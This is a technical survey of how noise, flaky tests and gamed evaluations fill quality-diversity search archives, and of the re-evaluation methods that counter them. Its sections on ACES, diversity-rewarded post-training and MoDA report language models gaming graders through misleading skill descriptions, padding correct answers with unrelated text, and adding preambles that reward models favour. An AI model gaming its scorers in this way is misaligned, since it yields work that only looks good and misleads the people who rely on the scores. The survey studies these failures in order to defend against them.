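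Irrelevant changes to the input affect better judges less, but still affect them. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32 per cent of the smallest judge's verdicts, compared with 12 to 15 per cent for a stronger family of judges. Meaningless padding also swayed the stronger judges, but less than it swayed the weaker ones.

Using several models may expose a blind spot in one of them, but it does not show which one is right. In *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public-sector uses, scores from three judges differed two to four times as much as repeated scores from one judge. Models may also share errors. When Yang and colleagues combined different models, the majority answer was less accurate than it would have been if the models' errors were independent.

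A grader that does well on a standard test can still be wrong about much of a search's archive. If a comment in the code causes the grader to misjudge one program in 1,000, its average accuracy on the test barely changes. But once the search stores such a program and copies it, many of the copies will keep the comment.

In adversarial testing, researchers use QD archives to collect inputs that lead a language model to give unsafe answers. Dharna and colleagues report that their grader began to classify safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with inputs that did not produce unsafe answers. They switched to a grader that compared answers instead of scoring them, which was harder to fool. But Yagubyan found that judges asked to compare often picked a winner even when their own separate scores were almost equal, so a newcomer could replace an elite without being better.

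### Puzzles that came with their own labels

ACES also uses a language model to assign descriptors. The model labels each puzzle with the skills needed to solve it, chosen from a list of 20 programming skills. Each combination of skills is a cell, and there are about 21,700 cells.

ACES uses the labels to steer the search as well as to sort the results. To make new puzzles, it picks a target cell at random, occupied or not, then finds the three nearest occupied cells and takes one puzzle from each, favouring harder ones. It shows these examples to a language model, the generator, and asks for puzzles that need the target skills.

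In preliminary experiments with ACES, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles whose descriptions listed the requested skills, although solving the puzzles did not require those skills. The labelling model relied on the descriptions, so the puzzles went into rare cells. ACES then often used these puzzles as examples, and the generator produced more puzzles with misleading descriptions.

A rough calculation shows how much more often a false label can get a puzzle into prompts. Suppose a mislabelled puzzle is alone in a remote cell, and that cell is among the three nearest for 1,000 possible targets. The puzzle will appear in about one prompt in 22. If a correctly labelled puzzle shares its cell with 19 others of equal difficulty, and the cell is among the three nearest for 100 targets, it will appear in about one prompt in 4,300. The mislabelled puzzle has this advantage even if it is very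 easy, because it has no competition in its cell.

In ACES, the instructions named the target skills, the generator repeated them, and the archive kept the results. Dharna and colleagues say the generator lied about the skills, but this simpler explanation is enough because ACES does not train the generator to fill cells.

The two accounts differ on the details. Dharna and colleagues report ten skills, not 20, and say the failure occurred in a test that started with only three puzzles. They say the solution was to show the labelling model only the code. According to Pourcel and colleagues, the labelling model still receives a description, but a language model writes it separately, without seeing the target skills. They say this reduces the problem, but warn that any label or score from a language model can still be manipulated in this way, so they also measured diversity in ways the search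 had not used.

Labelling these puzzles again would probably give the same false labels, so the entries could look reproducible. In the warehouse, an engineer can reduce this risk by labelling a robot from its recorded path and hiding the program, including its comments and function names, from the labelling model.

### A correct answer followed by irrelevant text

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained language models to give answers that were both good and varied. Their method generates several responses to the same question, then adjusts the model so that it is more likely to produce responses with high combined scores for quality and diversity. It does not use a MAP-Elites archive.

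To measure diversity, a separate program converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The method puts the similarities between all the embeddings in a table and calculates its determinant, a single number that is larger when the responses differ more. For two responses with similarity $c$, it is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2.$$

Two correct solutions to the same problem might have a similarity of 0.95, which gives a score of about 0.10. If adding unrelated text to one of them lowers the similarity to 0.5, the score rises to 0.75, although the mathematics has not changed. (The actual method adds a constant to the table to keep training stable, but the incentive is the same.)

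The model learned to game the diversity score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The quality reward checked only the final answer, while the diversity score covered the whole response. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then started on an unrelated question about powers of five. The extra text made the response look different, and the model still got the quality reward for its correct answer.

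Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the question and the response, so that unrelated text would earn less. But when they asked how many hours a man called Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, the model gave the right answer and then invented a problem about Bobby's dog. The added text resembled the question but did not help answer it.

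The exploit disappeared when a reward model, a program trained to score the quality of a whole response, replaced the answer check. With the reward model, at least one of ten responses was correct on 91.2 per cent of problems, compared with 87.9 per cent for training without a diversity score. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, at 76.3 and 76.8 per cent. Some of the added variety therefore seems to have been useful.

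Another of their tests shows that the formula for diversity matters too. They trained a model to recommend cities and sampled 100 answers. Training on quality alone gave Tokyo 97 times. Rewarding the average distance between answers gave New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times, because two groups far apart are enough to raise the average. Rewarding the determinant gave 11 different cities.

The same exploit could occur in MAP-Elites whenever the descriptor covers something that fitness ignores. The touch-and-go robots' many routes through the aisles are an example, comparable to the text after the correct answer. However, Chen and colleagues' training pushes the model towards larger differences, whereas MAP-Elites only keeps differences that mutation produces. The study therefore shows how the exploit works but doesn't show how often it would appear in an archive.

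### Rewarding diversity only in good answers

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a training method that also has no archive but makes it harder to earn a reward for bad variety. A language model answers each question six times, under instructions such as "You are role 1" and "You are role 2". The reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i=\lambda_q\,q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,d_i+\text{penalties},$$

where $q_i$ is a quality reward, $d_i$ measures diversity, and $\lambda_q$ and $\lambda_d$ are weights. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the response is good enough and 0 otherwise, so a poor response earns nothing for being different. This resembles minimal criteria novelty search, but the standard changes from question to question.

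To set the threshold for passing, a reward model scores five answers from the original, untrained model. The threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is $2+0.5\times(8-5)=3.5$. An answer can therefore pass with a score below the original model's average.

The diversity term is the distance from a response to its nearest neighbour among the other five. Two near-identical responses both score close to zero, however far they are from the rest, so forming two groups does not raise the score here, although it did in the city test. The penalties are for excessive length, switching languages, and faulty formatting or mentioning the role.

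The researchers trained versions of the model with parts of the reward removed or changed. The table gives average accuracy on seven standard tests, with and without the role instructions. It also gives the diversity of answers to open-ended questions, measured by the distance between embeddings.

| Training | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
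| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Full method, with gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The models with the highest measured diversity were almost useless when given a role. Adding the quality and diversity scores together gave little protection, because with a diversity weight of 10 a response could make up for poor quality by being very different. The gate prevents this, and in the full method accuracy stayed high even with a diversity weight of 100.

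The six roles seem to matter less than the gate. A version trained with the same role for every response reached a diversity of 0.239, close to the full method's 0.257.

The gate's reliability depends on the grader. The reward model favoured long answers, and another model trained with MoDA, GLM-4-9B, learned to add preambles such as "As a model". On one creative-writing test, removing them raised its quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below its score of 4.14 before training. GLM-4-9B also needed a much heavier penalty to stop it mixing languages, and such penalties cover only behaviours that someone has already noticed.

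### Checked answers to faulty problems

Mathematics seems to avoid the problem of unreliable graders, because a program can check an answer. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) combines MAP-Elites with word problems that have stored answers. Its system trains a language model on problems from an archive while the same model writes new ones. The archive's cells sort problems by setting, such as economic, scientific or recreational.

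The model makes new problems in three ways. It can move a problem to another setting, add an irrelevant sentence, or change the mathematics and work out a new answer. Fitness is learnability,

$$\ell=p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model's answer matches the stored one. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time. It is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails, since neither gives it anything to learn from.

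The check only tests whether two answers match, so it can't detect a wrong stored answer or a question with more than one reasonable reading. In one published example, fog crosses a city 72 miles wide, starting at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slowing "uniformly" to half that speed. The stored answer of 384 minutes is right if the fog slows steadily over time. The program would mark an answer of about 399 minutes wrong, although it is correct if the fog slows steadily with distance.

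Learnability filters out some faulty problems. Suppose the right answer is 40 but the archive stores 45. A model that always answers 40 never matches, so the problem scores zero. But if the model mistakenly answers 45 on half of its attempts, the problem gets the highest possible score. This is a particular risk when the same model both writes the answers and tries to reproduce them.

Röpke and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of changes to the archive and used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, to judge which problems were valid. Before training, 22 per cent of problems were invalid when the model changed only the setting, and 44 per cent when it used all three kinds of change. With the trained models, the figures were 36 and 37 per cent respectively. These rates depend on GPT-5-mini's judgement, which may miss some kinds of error.

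Training also reversed the relationship between a problem's learnability score and its validity. Higher-scoring problems were less likely to be invalid for the original model, so the score worked as a filter, but they were more likely to be invalid for the trained models. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger model struggles to write new problems that are both correct and hard enough for it, and that faulty problems therefore make up a larger share of the high-scoring ones.

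DéjàQ limits the spread of errors by regularly replacing some of the archive with original problems, choosing heavily altered problems less often as parents, rejecting new versions whose wording is too close to the parent's, and updating old learnability scores. None of these steps checks whether a stored answer is right. In a separate test, up to ten successive changes did not make problems more likely to be invalid, although some chains of changes ended early because the model's output was unusable.

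Despite the faulty problems, training with DéjàQ raised accuracy from 88.0 to 94.1 per cent on new problems of the same kind. Even the version that changed only the setting achieved this, so variety can be useful for training without changing the mathematics. A training set can include some bad entries because each has only a small effect on the model. In a search for loopholes, however, an engineer has to investigate entries one by one, and each faulty one wastes time.

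## How much of the search budget do these failures use up?

A spurious entry holds its cell because of a lucky score, a misplaced descriptor or a trick. The search uses an evaluation on the entry itself and more on its offspring, and a person later has to find out what the entry really is.

Suppose a warehouse search evaluates 100,000 candidates and ends with 2,500 occupied cells, of which 1,000 are spurious. Evaluating those 1,000 robots took only 1 per cent of the budget, but evaluating their offspring took far more. Parents are selected uniformly from the occupied cells, so the spurious share of parents is about the same as the spurious share of cells. That share ends at 40 per cent. If it rose steadily from zero, it averaged 20 per cent, and about 20,000 evaluations went to the offspring of spurious parents. Reviewing the 1,000 entries at five minutes each would take a person about 83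 hours.

Some of those 20,000 evaluations may still be useful, because a robot that cuts through the red zone may have a child that drives round it. The loss depends on how much less productive spurious parents are than sound ones. If spurious parents lead to new loopholes half as often, the search makes $0.8+0.2\times 0.5=0.9$ times as many discoveries as it would have with sound parents only, a loss of 10 per cent.

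In real archives $q$ can be higher. Flageat and Cully say that most solutions in a final collection may be lucky. The drone archive lost 76 per cent of its entries on re-evaluation, though some of those may not have been spurious. Neither study measured how productive the spurious parents were.

Published budgets can also leave out the evaluations used for checking. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) excludes from its search budget the re-evaluations used to correct an archive. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but an engineer has to budget for them. Correcting 2,500 entries with 512 evaluations each would take 1.28 million evaluations, almost 13 times as many as the search.

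### A thousand false alarms for ten loopholes

Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 candidates are real intent violations. An automatic check flags all ten for review, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other candidates by mistake, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. The share of flagged candidates that are real is

$$\frac{10}{10+1{,}000}\approx 1\%.$$

The check classifies 99 per cent of candidates correctly, but real violations are so rare that 99 per cent of the candidates it flags are false positives.

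Simulating each flagged robot once more takes about 1,010 evaluations, or 1 per cent of the original budget. If the errors in the second run are independent of those in the first, only 1 per cent of the false alarms, about 10, recur. Half of the remaining flags are then correct, and reviewing them all takes less than two hours instead of 84.

But repeating the simulation doesn't remove tricks that work every time. A check for robots that satisfy both rules and drive unusually far would flag a robot that circles beside the dock and then charges normally, however often the simulation runs. The table adds 300 such robots to the example.

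| Stage | Real violations | Random false alarms | Repeatable tricks | Share that is real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | 10 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.8% | 109 hours |
| After one repeat | 10 | 10 | 300 | 3.1% | 27 hours |
| After two repeats | 10 | About 0 | 300 | 3.2% | 26 hours |

The second repeat is almost useless, because nearly everything left on the list is reproducible.

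Repeating runs can also discard real violations. If each of the ten loopholes appears on only 80 per cent of runs, requiring each to appear again on a second run discards two of them on average.

An archive also limits reviewing, by capping the number of entries. A grid of 100 cells can hold at most 100, so nobody has to review 1,310. But a false alarm with an inflated margin may already occupy a cell and keep a real violation out of it, so the engineer may never see the loophole.

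### Searching for exploits in NHL 26

Electronic Arts has searched for exploits in its ice-hockey game NHL 26. Human playtesters look for tactics that work too well against the computer-controlled goalkeeper, and they have to repeat the search whenever developers change the game. To automate part of this work, Fuchs and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a lone attacker on a pre-release version. The attacker received a reward for each goal and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and taking promising shots. To keep the exploits within human ability, the researchers gave it only some of a human player's controls and let it act only once every five frames.

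The researchers ran ordinary training 20 times from different random starts, and each run took between 16 and 152 minutes. Nine attackers learned a snapshot from the left of the goal, and eleven learned a backhand from the right.

A new method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains attackers one after another and withholds the reward for strategies that earlier attackers found. It describes a strategy by its average shot position and most common shot type over 100 goals. Later attackers get no reward for shots of the same type within 2 metres of that position. Training stops when an attacker reaches a 90 per cent scoring chance or has not improved for 50,000 steps. RAID discards any strategy that scores less than 10 per cent of the time.

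Unlike MAP-Elites, RAID has no grid and trains each attacker from scratch instead of breeding it from stored solutions. A faulty record therefore has no offspring, but it can waste a whole iteration, which took about an hour and a half on average.

On a single PC, one run of 10 iterations took 14 hours and another of 30 took 48. In the longer run, the first ten attackers all passed the 10 per cent cutoff, but 11 of the next 20 failed, so more than a third of the iterations added nothing. Fuchs and colleagues stopped because only three of the last 11 iterations produced a strategy worth keeping. If all iterations took equally long, the first 19 produced 16 such strategies at just under two hours each, while the last 11 took almost six hours per strategy. They attribute the failures mainly to earlier attackers having already found most of the good strategies, so the failure rate doesn't measure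 waste from noise or gaming.

When the researchers showed their first results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had found in sessions lasting hours. Those exploits were still present because the game version was out of date. A person had to review the results because RAID can't distinguish an exploit from a shot that the designers meant to work. The researchers do not report how many of the other strategies were unwanted.

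Some attackers learned to score without shooting. With the original descriptor, the program recorded a strategy only when the attacker took a shot, so it stored nothing for these goals and could not withhold the reward from later attackers who scored the same way. The revised descriptor uses the puck's last position before the goal if there was no shot.

Averaging caused the other failure. One attacker shot from either of two places, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots came from more than 2 metres from the average position. Later attackers could still earn rewards for shooting from those positions. If an attacker shot equally often from two places 5 metres apart, the average would be 2.5 metres from each, and the rule would exclude neither.

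### Collisions that disappear on a second run

Researchers who test self-driving cars have measured some of this wasted search effort more directly. They search for simulated traffic scenarios in which the car breaks a safety requirement, and they call a test flaky if its result changes when they run it again.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The number of violations changed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6 per cent). In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator tested with a different driving program, it changed in 3 of 1,000. Of the violations in CARLA, the number of collisions between vehicles often changed, but the number of red lights the car ran hardly did.

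Traffic can greatly increase the share of tests that give inconsistent results, even when the simulator and the driving program stay the same. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) ran each test ten times in the BeamNG simulator. About 1 per cent of tests changed between pass and fail across runs when the car was alone on a single-lane road. In a small town with other vehicles, between 22 and 74 per cent did, depending on the requirement.

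The system under test can also cause the variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of a program that uses a randomised search to assign lifts to passengers, so it may send a different lift each time.

These figures cover all tests, but engineers mainly review the ones that a search has flagged. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, of which 658 ended in a collision. They then reran each scenario nine times. Each rerun reproduced 86 to 91 per cent of the collisions, and 72 per cent recurred in all nine reruns.

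In the warehouse example, one repeat cut the list from 1,010 robots to 20. Here, one repeat would remove only about one collision in ten, so most of the reviewing would remain.

Discarding collisions that don't recur in a single repeat would also remove some real faults. In one scenario, the car sometimes pulled up beside a vehicle waiting at a red light, then turned across its path and hit it. In 16 of 20 runs the car stayed behind the vehicle and avoided the collision, so a single repeat would probably not have reproduced the fault. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared. The others showed unstable driving or ordinary variations that could point to real failures.

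Amini and colleagues also compared random searches that ran 1,000 tests once each with random searches that ran 1,000 tests ten times each. A test counted as failing if any of its runs failed.

| Driving program | Requirement | Failing tests, one run each | Failing tests, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pylot, in CARLA | Stay in lane | 0 | 12 |
| Pylot, in CARLA | Avoid other vehicles | 19 | 66 |
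| BeamNG's own | Stay in lane | 240 | 669 |
| BeamNG's own | Avoid other vehicles | 712 | 744 |
| BeamNG's own | Avoid fixed objects | 325 | 328 |
| BeamNG's own | Reach the destination | 129 | 227 |

Single runs missed many tests that could fail, but the other searches used ten times as many simulations. In five of the six rows, single runs found more failing tests per simulation. Counting the worst of ten runs is also similar to keeping a lucky score, because one bad run is enough to flag a test.

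The study also reports large increases in failing tests for CARLA's built-in driving program, such as from 203 to 611 on the requirement to stay in lane. These are hard to reconcile with its finding that only 6 per cent of that program's tests changed verdict on this requirement over ten runs. At that rate, repetition should have added about 60 failing tests, not 408.

None of this work measures how many evaluations went to the offspring of these failures, so there is nothing to compare with the warehouse figure of 20,000. Amini and colleagues used random tests, which have no parents. Osikowicz and colleagues explain that unreliable results can misdirect a search that uses earlier scenarios to generate new ones, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search relying on one simulator may evolve flaky tests.

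### Reported errors that were not errors

A test can fail on every run without revealing a fault in the system. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) gives the example of a computer network that slows down because the test sends more traffic than the network could ever carry. Such failures are especially wasteful when each test takes a long time to run.

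In driving tests, these failures seem to be a minority. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports a manual review of 2,731 failures that searches found in six driving systems. The reviewers attributed between 80 and 88 per cent of each system's failures to the system itself, which leaves about 450 with other causes.

Failure records can also be unreliable. In *Bug2Scenario* (2026), 169 of 1,000 simulated drives triggered at least one failure detector. A manual audit contradicted the recorded failure type in 13 of those cases and was inconclusive in another 19. Red-light violations appeared in 150 of the 169, so a reviewer reading the whole list would have seen much the same problem repeatedly.

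Invalid tests can be much more common for image classifiers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied five programs that search for pictures a classifier gets wrong. For house numbers, each program had to turn a picture of a 5 into one that the classifier read as something else. The programs reported every such picture as an error, on the assumption that it still showed a 5. But people sometimes saw no digit or a different one. One picture had turned into a 1, so the classifier was correct not to label it a 5.

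The table gives the results for house numbers, based on pictures that two people judged the same way. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Program | People could see a digit | Of those, still a 5 | Real errors per 100 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61 |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48 |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37 |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8 |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5 |

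Running the classifier again would not remove these false errors, because it would give the same picture the same label. The problem also depends on the task. When four of the programs altered photographs of pizza, at least 83 per cent of the recognisable results still showed pizza.

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people to judge 1,080 pictures, with two people judging each one. The two disagreed on about a quarter of the house-number pictures, so even with this much reviewing, many cases remained unsettled.

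An automatic filter saves effort but may discard good tests. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports that the share of invalid generated inputs ranged from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the generator and the classifier. An automatic validator judged validity by comparing new pictures with the classifier's training data. When Riccio and Tonella tested this validator, it accepted only 35 per cent of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, whereas people accepted 81 per cent. It rejected many readable digits because their backgrounds were not completely black. Such a filter could be a particular problem in a search for loopholes, which are often unusual too.

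### Counting the loopholes a search misses

None of these studies measures how many intent violations a search missed because spurious entries used up its budget. Amini and colleagues counted violations of written requirements, not loopholes in them. The NHL 26 study looked for unwanted behaviour, but it reports only the six matches, not how many known exploits the search missed.

An engineer could measure the loss by writing a specification with, say, 20 known loopholes and running the same search with and without noise, using the same number of evaluations. The difference in how many loopholes the two runs found would be the loss from noise. To measure the loss from descriptor gaming, the engineer could compare an easily tricked descriptor with a corrected one. Neither experiment would need a person to review every entry, because a program could recognise the 20 loopholes.

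## Does evaluating candidates again solve the problem, and at what cost?

Evaluating a candidate again usually exposes a lucky score or a misplaced descriptor, because the same noise is unlikely to recur. It doesn't help when a candidate games the evaluation in a way that works on every run. Each repeat also uses an evaluation that could have gone to a new candidate, so researchers have designed algorithms that differ mainly in which candidates they re-evaluate and when.

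### Averaging every candidate

The simplest method, fixed averaging, evaluates every new candidate the same number of times and gives MAP-Elites the candidate's average fitness and average descriptor. The candidate replaces the elite in its cell if its average fitness is higher. The search never re-evaluates elites, so a lucky average can last as long as a lucky score from a single evaluation, though it is usually less inflated.

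Averaging $n$ independent readings divides the standard deviation of the error by $\sqrt n$. The robot that cuts 0.3 metres into the red zone is filmed by a camera whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, which averaging four readings reduces to 0.1 metres. The robot then passes only if the average is at least three standard deviations too high, which has a probability of 0.135 per cent. But a search that evaluates 100 equivalent copies of the robot still has about a 13 per cent chance of passing at least one.

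| Evaluations per copy | Total for 100 copies | Chance that one copy passes | Chance that at least one passes | Expected best average (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.7% | 99.9% | +0.20 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.135% | 13% | −0.05 |
| 16 | 1,600 | About one in a billion | About one in 10 million | −0.17 |

Averaging 16 readings makes the chance of a false pass negligible, but it takes 16 times as many evaluations. The search can avoid most of the extra evaluations by evaluating each copy once, then giving 15 more evaluations only to the copies that appear to pass. About seven do, so the total is roughly 200 evaluations. A copy still needs a positive average over all 16 readings to pass, so a false pass is no more likely than before. The drawback is that the search rejects more good robots. A robot with a true margin of +0.1 metres fails on its first reading 31 per cent of the time, whereas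 an average of 16 readings would reject it about 2 per cent of the time.

These figures hold only if errors are independent between readings. If half the variance comes from an error that affects all of a robot's readings equally, taking 16 readings reduces the robot's chance of a false pass only from 6.7 to about 2 per cent.

Averaging also works badly when a few readings are wildly wrong. Suppose that in one reading out of 20, the camera loses track of the robot and adds 10 metres to the margin. A set of 16 readings then has a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one fault, and a single fault raises the red-zone robot's average from about −0.3 to about +0.3 metres. The median barely moves unless at least half the readings are faulty, which happens in fewer than one in a million sets. *When resampling to cope with noise use median not mean* (2019) proves that, for some kinds of noise,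 averaging can't solve certain problems efficiently even with many more samples. Using the median instead lengthens the search only by a logarithmic factor, which stays small even for large problems. The median is a good choice when the camera is at fault, but if the robot itself occasionally drives badly, using the median can hide behaviour that an engineer needs to know about.

### Fewer candidates and lost stepping stones

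A fair comparison must give every algorithm the same number of evaluations. In 2025, Flageat and colleagues allowed 1,024 per generation. Plain MAP-Elites tested 1,024 new robots once each, while fixed averaging tested 32 new robots 32 times each. Averaging did well when the descriptors were noisy, but it explored poorly on harder control tasks such as Ant.

Testing fewer robots is one likely reason. Another is that averaging rejects fragile solutions that could have led to better ones. Imagine a walking robot that falls over at the start on nine runs out of ten, and on the tenth walks 10 metres into an empty cell. With one evaluation, it has a 10 per cent chance of entering that cell, and one of its mutated copies may then reach it reliably. With 32 evaluations, its average position is about 1 metre from the start, where it competes with every other robot that falls over.

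The 2025 comparison can't separate these explanations, because averaging reduced the number of robots tested and also changed which ones entered the archive. The drone-swarm experiment tested the same number of controllers in each search. Averaging ten evaluations left slightly more entries after correction than using a single evaluation, so averaging did not seem to reduce exploration there. But a drone swarm can't fall over, so that search may have had fewer fragile stepping stones to lose.

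### Re-evaluating elites when newcomers challenge them

Justesen and colleagues tried to save evaluations by concentrating them on cases where a new candidate and an elite perform similarly. In their method, adaptive sampling, a new candidate can replace an elite only if it is still better after being evaluated as many times as the elite. Whenever a new candidate fails to replace an elite, the search evaluates the elite once more.

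Suppose the red-zone robot holds a cell with a single reading of +0.20 metres. A touch-and-go robot with a true margin of +0.10 gets a reading of +0.05 and loses. Plain MAP-Elites would discard it and leave the red-zone robot's score at +0.20. Adaptive sampling also discards it, but evaluates the red-zone robot again. The new reading is −0.35, which lowers that robot's average to −0.075. When another touch-and-go robot arrives with a reading of +0.12, the search evaluates it a second time to match the elite's two evaluations. The second reading is +0.06, so its average is +0.09 and it takes the cell.

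A few more evaluations are usually enough to expose an elite like this. The chance that its average stays positive is 31 per cent after one more evaluation, 8 per cent after two and 2 per cent after three. Evaluating all 100 copies three more times would take 300 evaluations.

Evaluating an elite again can also show that it is in the wrong cell. Justesen and colleagues tested one version that leaves such elites in place and another that moves them. Moving an elite can leave its old cell empty, so the second version also stores several runners-up in each cell as replacements. The number of solutions a cell can store is its depth. The researchers report that their additions improved the quality of solutions on a noisy test function and the variety of behaviour in a simulated two-legged walker.

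Adaptive sampling performed much better when elites could move between cells. In 2020, Flageat and Cully compared versions with and without this movement on three tasks with noisy fitness and descriptors, giving every method the same total number of evaluations. Adaptive sampling without movement did worse than plain MAP-Elites, because repeated evaluations kept confirming the high fitness of a good robot in the wrong cell, and even a lucky newcomer could not replace it. When elites could move, the method performed about as well as averaging 50 evaluations of every candidate, and reached that level sooner.

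Adaptive sampling re-evaluates an elite only when a newcomer lands in its cell. In the warehouse, a wandering robot that once drove more than 90 metres by chance may sit in a cell that almost no other robot reaches, and its recorded distance will not be checked until one does.

The contests are also slow on modern hardware. It can simulate thousands of robots at once, but each result determines which robots need another evaluation. Parallel adaptive sampling reduces the waiting by holding newcomers in a buffer and re-evaluating many newcomers and elites together. According to Flageat and colleagues, a generation can involve up to $b+bd$ re-evaluations, where $b$ is the number of newcomers and $d$ is the depth, or the number of robots stored per cell. With 100 newcomers and a depth of eight, that is up to 900 re-evaluations, so it is hard to plan how much computation a generation will need.

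### Re-evaluating the whole archive

Archive-sampling re-evaluates every stored solution in every generation, including the runners-up, so elites are checked even if nothing has challenged them. It combines the new results with the old ones and places the solutions in the archive again. An elite loses its place if its updated descriptor belongs in another cell or if another solution in its cell now has higher fitness. The evaluations can all run in parallel.

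The number of re-evaluations grows with the archive. With two solutions per cell, a full grid of 256 cells needs 512 re-evaluations per generation, half of a budget of 1,024. If each new robot gets two evaluations, the rest of the budget covers 256 of them. A full grid of 1,024 cells needs 2,048 re-evaluations, twice the budget. Flageat and colleagues therefore could not run the method on two of their tasks.

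Even when enough evaluations are available for the method, it uses as many on a runner-up as on the elite above it, and it keeps re-evaluating robots whose values are already well estimated. A robot that has stayed in an archive for 100 generations has at least 100 readings. If the camera's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, averaging 100 readings reduces the error to about 2 centimetres, and another reading will hardly change the average.

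### Replacing elites without re-evaluating them

Deep-Grid, which Flageat and Cully introduced in 2020, avoids repeated evaluations. Each cell holds up to 50 solutions. When a cell is full, each new solution replaces a random one in the cell, even if the new one has lower fitness. To choose a parent, the search picks an occupied cell at random, then picks a solution from that cell with probability proportional to fitness.

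If the red-zone robot enters such a cell with a lucky reading of +0.20, each later arrival has a 1 in 50 chance of replacing it, so it has an even chance of being gone after about 34 arrivals. Good robots are replaced just as quickly, but they leave more descendants in the cell. With 1 added to every margin to keep the fitness positive, a touch-and-go robot with an accurate score of 1.1 becomes a parent about 1.6 times as often as a red-zone robot with an accurate score of 0.7. If a robot really belongs in the cell, its offspring are also more likely to land there. The cell should fill with near-copies of a good robot, whose separate readings act as repeated evaluations of it.

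This assumes that solutions with similar descriptors have similar fitness, which may not be true for the warehouse descriptors. Two robots can drive the same distance and spend the same time near the shelves, even though one has a margin of 0.4 metres and the other drives into the red zone.

In the 2020 comparison, Deep-Grid scored highest on all three measures. About 80 per cent of its cells were correctly placed, compared with fewer than 20 per cent for plain MAP-Elites. But the two figures measure different things. For MAP-Elites, Flageat and Cully re-evaluated the one robot in each cell 50 times. For Deep-Grid, they drew a robot from each cell 50 times, often getting different ones, and averaged the results. The 80 per cent therefore describes the average behaviour of a cell's population, and gives less assurance that any one robot taken from the cell belongs there.

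They also tuned Deep-Grid's mutation rate to 5 per cent, because the method depends on close copies, and kept the other methods at the usual 10 per cent. The noise had the same spread for every solution, so the test did not include erratic robots competing with steady ones.

### Spending a quarter of the budget on stored elites

Extract-MAP-Elites, the new method in the 2025 comparison, sets aside a fixed 25 per cent of each generation's evaluations for solutions already in the archive. With 128 evaluations per generation, it can test 96 new robots once each and use the other 32 on stored ones. Each cell holds up to eight robots, ranked by fitness, and the search repeats these steps:

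1. It copies and mutates top-ranked robots to make newcomers, as MAP-Elites does.
2. It picks stored robots at random for re-evaluation, strongly favouring those near the top of their cells, and takes them out of the archive.
3. It evaluates the newcomers and the extracted robots together, and adds each result to the robot's own list of readings.
4. It uses all of a robot's readings to estimate its fitness and descriptor, then inserts newcomers and extracted robots by the same rules.

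An elite loses its place if its new estimate puts it in another cell or ranks it below another robot in the same cell. Because the elite is taken out first, its old record doesn't help it stay. The next robot in the cell takes its place, and the finished archive contains only the top robot from each cell.

The method doesn't need neighbouring solutions to have similar fitness, but repeated readings must converge on the right value, so re-evaluation would not remove an error common to all of them. Because re-evaluation gets a fixed share of the evaluations, the number of re-evaluations doesn't grow with the archive. In the previous example of 100,000 evaluations and 2,500 occupied cells, a quarter of the evaluations would provide 25,000 re-evaluations, or about ten per occupied cell. The final elites might get fewer, because some re-evaluations would go to runners-up and to elites that later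 lost their places.

The table shows how the methods compared on corrected QD-score, the summed fitness after placing the archive's solutions again using accurate estimates.

| Method | Where it did well | Where it had trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed averaging, 32 evaluations | Tasks with noisy descriptors | Harder control tasks, especially Ant |
| Adaptive sampling | The simulated arm | Controllers with many adjustable numbers |
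| Archive-sampling | Among the best on the arm and Walker | Too expensive for Ant and the six-legged robot |
| Deep-Grid | Tasks with little descriptor noise | Ant, and the arm with noisy descriptors |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | Matched the best method on every task and beat all others on Ant | None reported |

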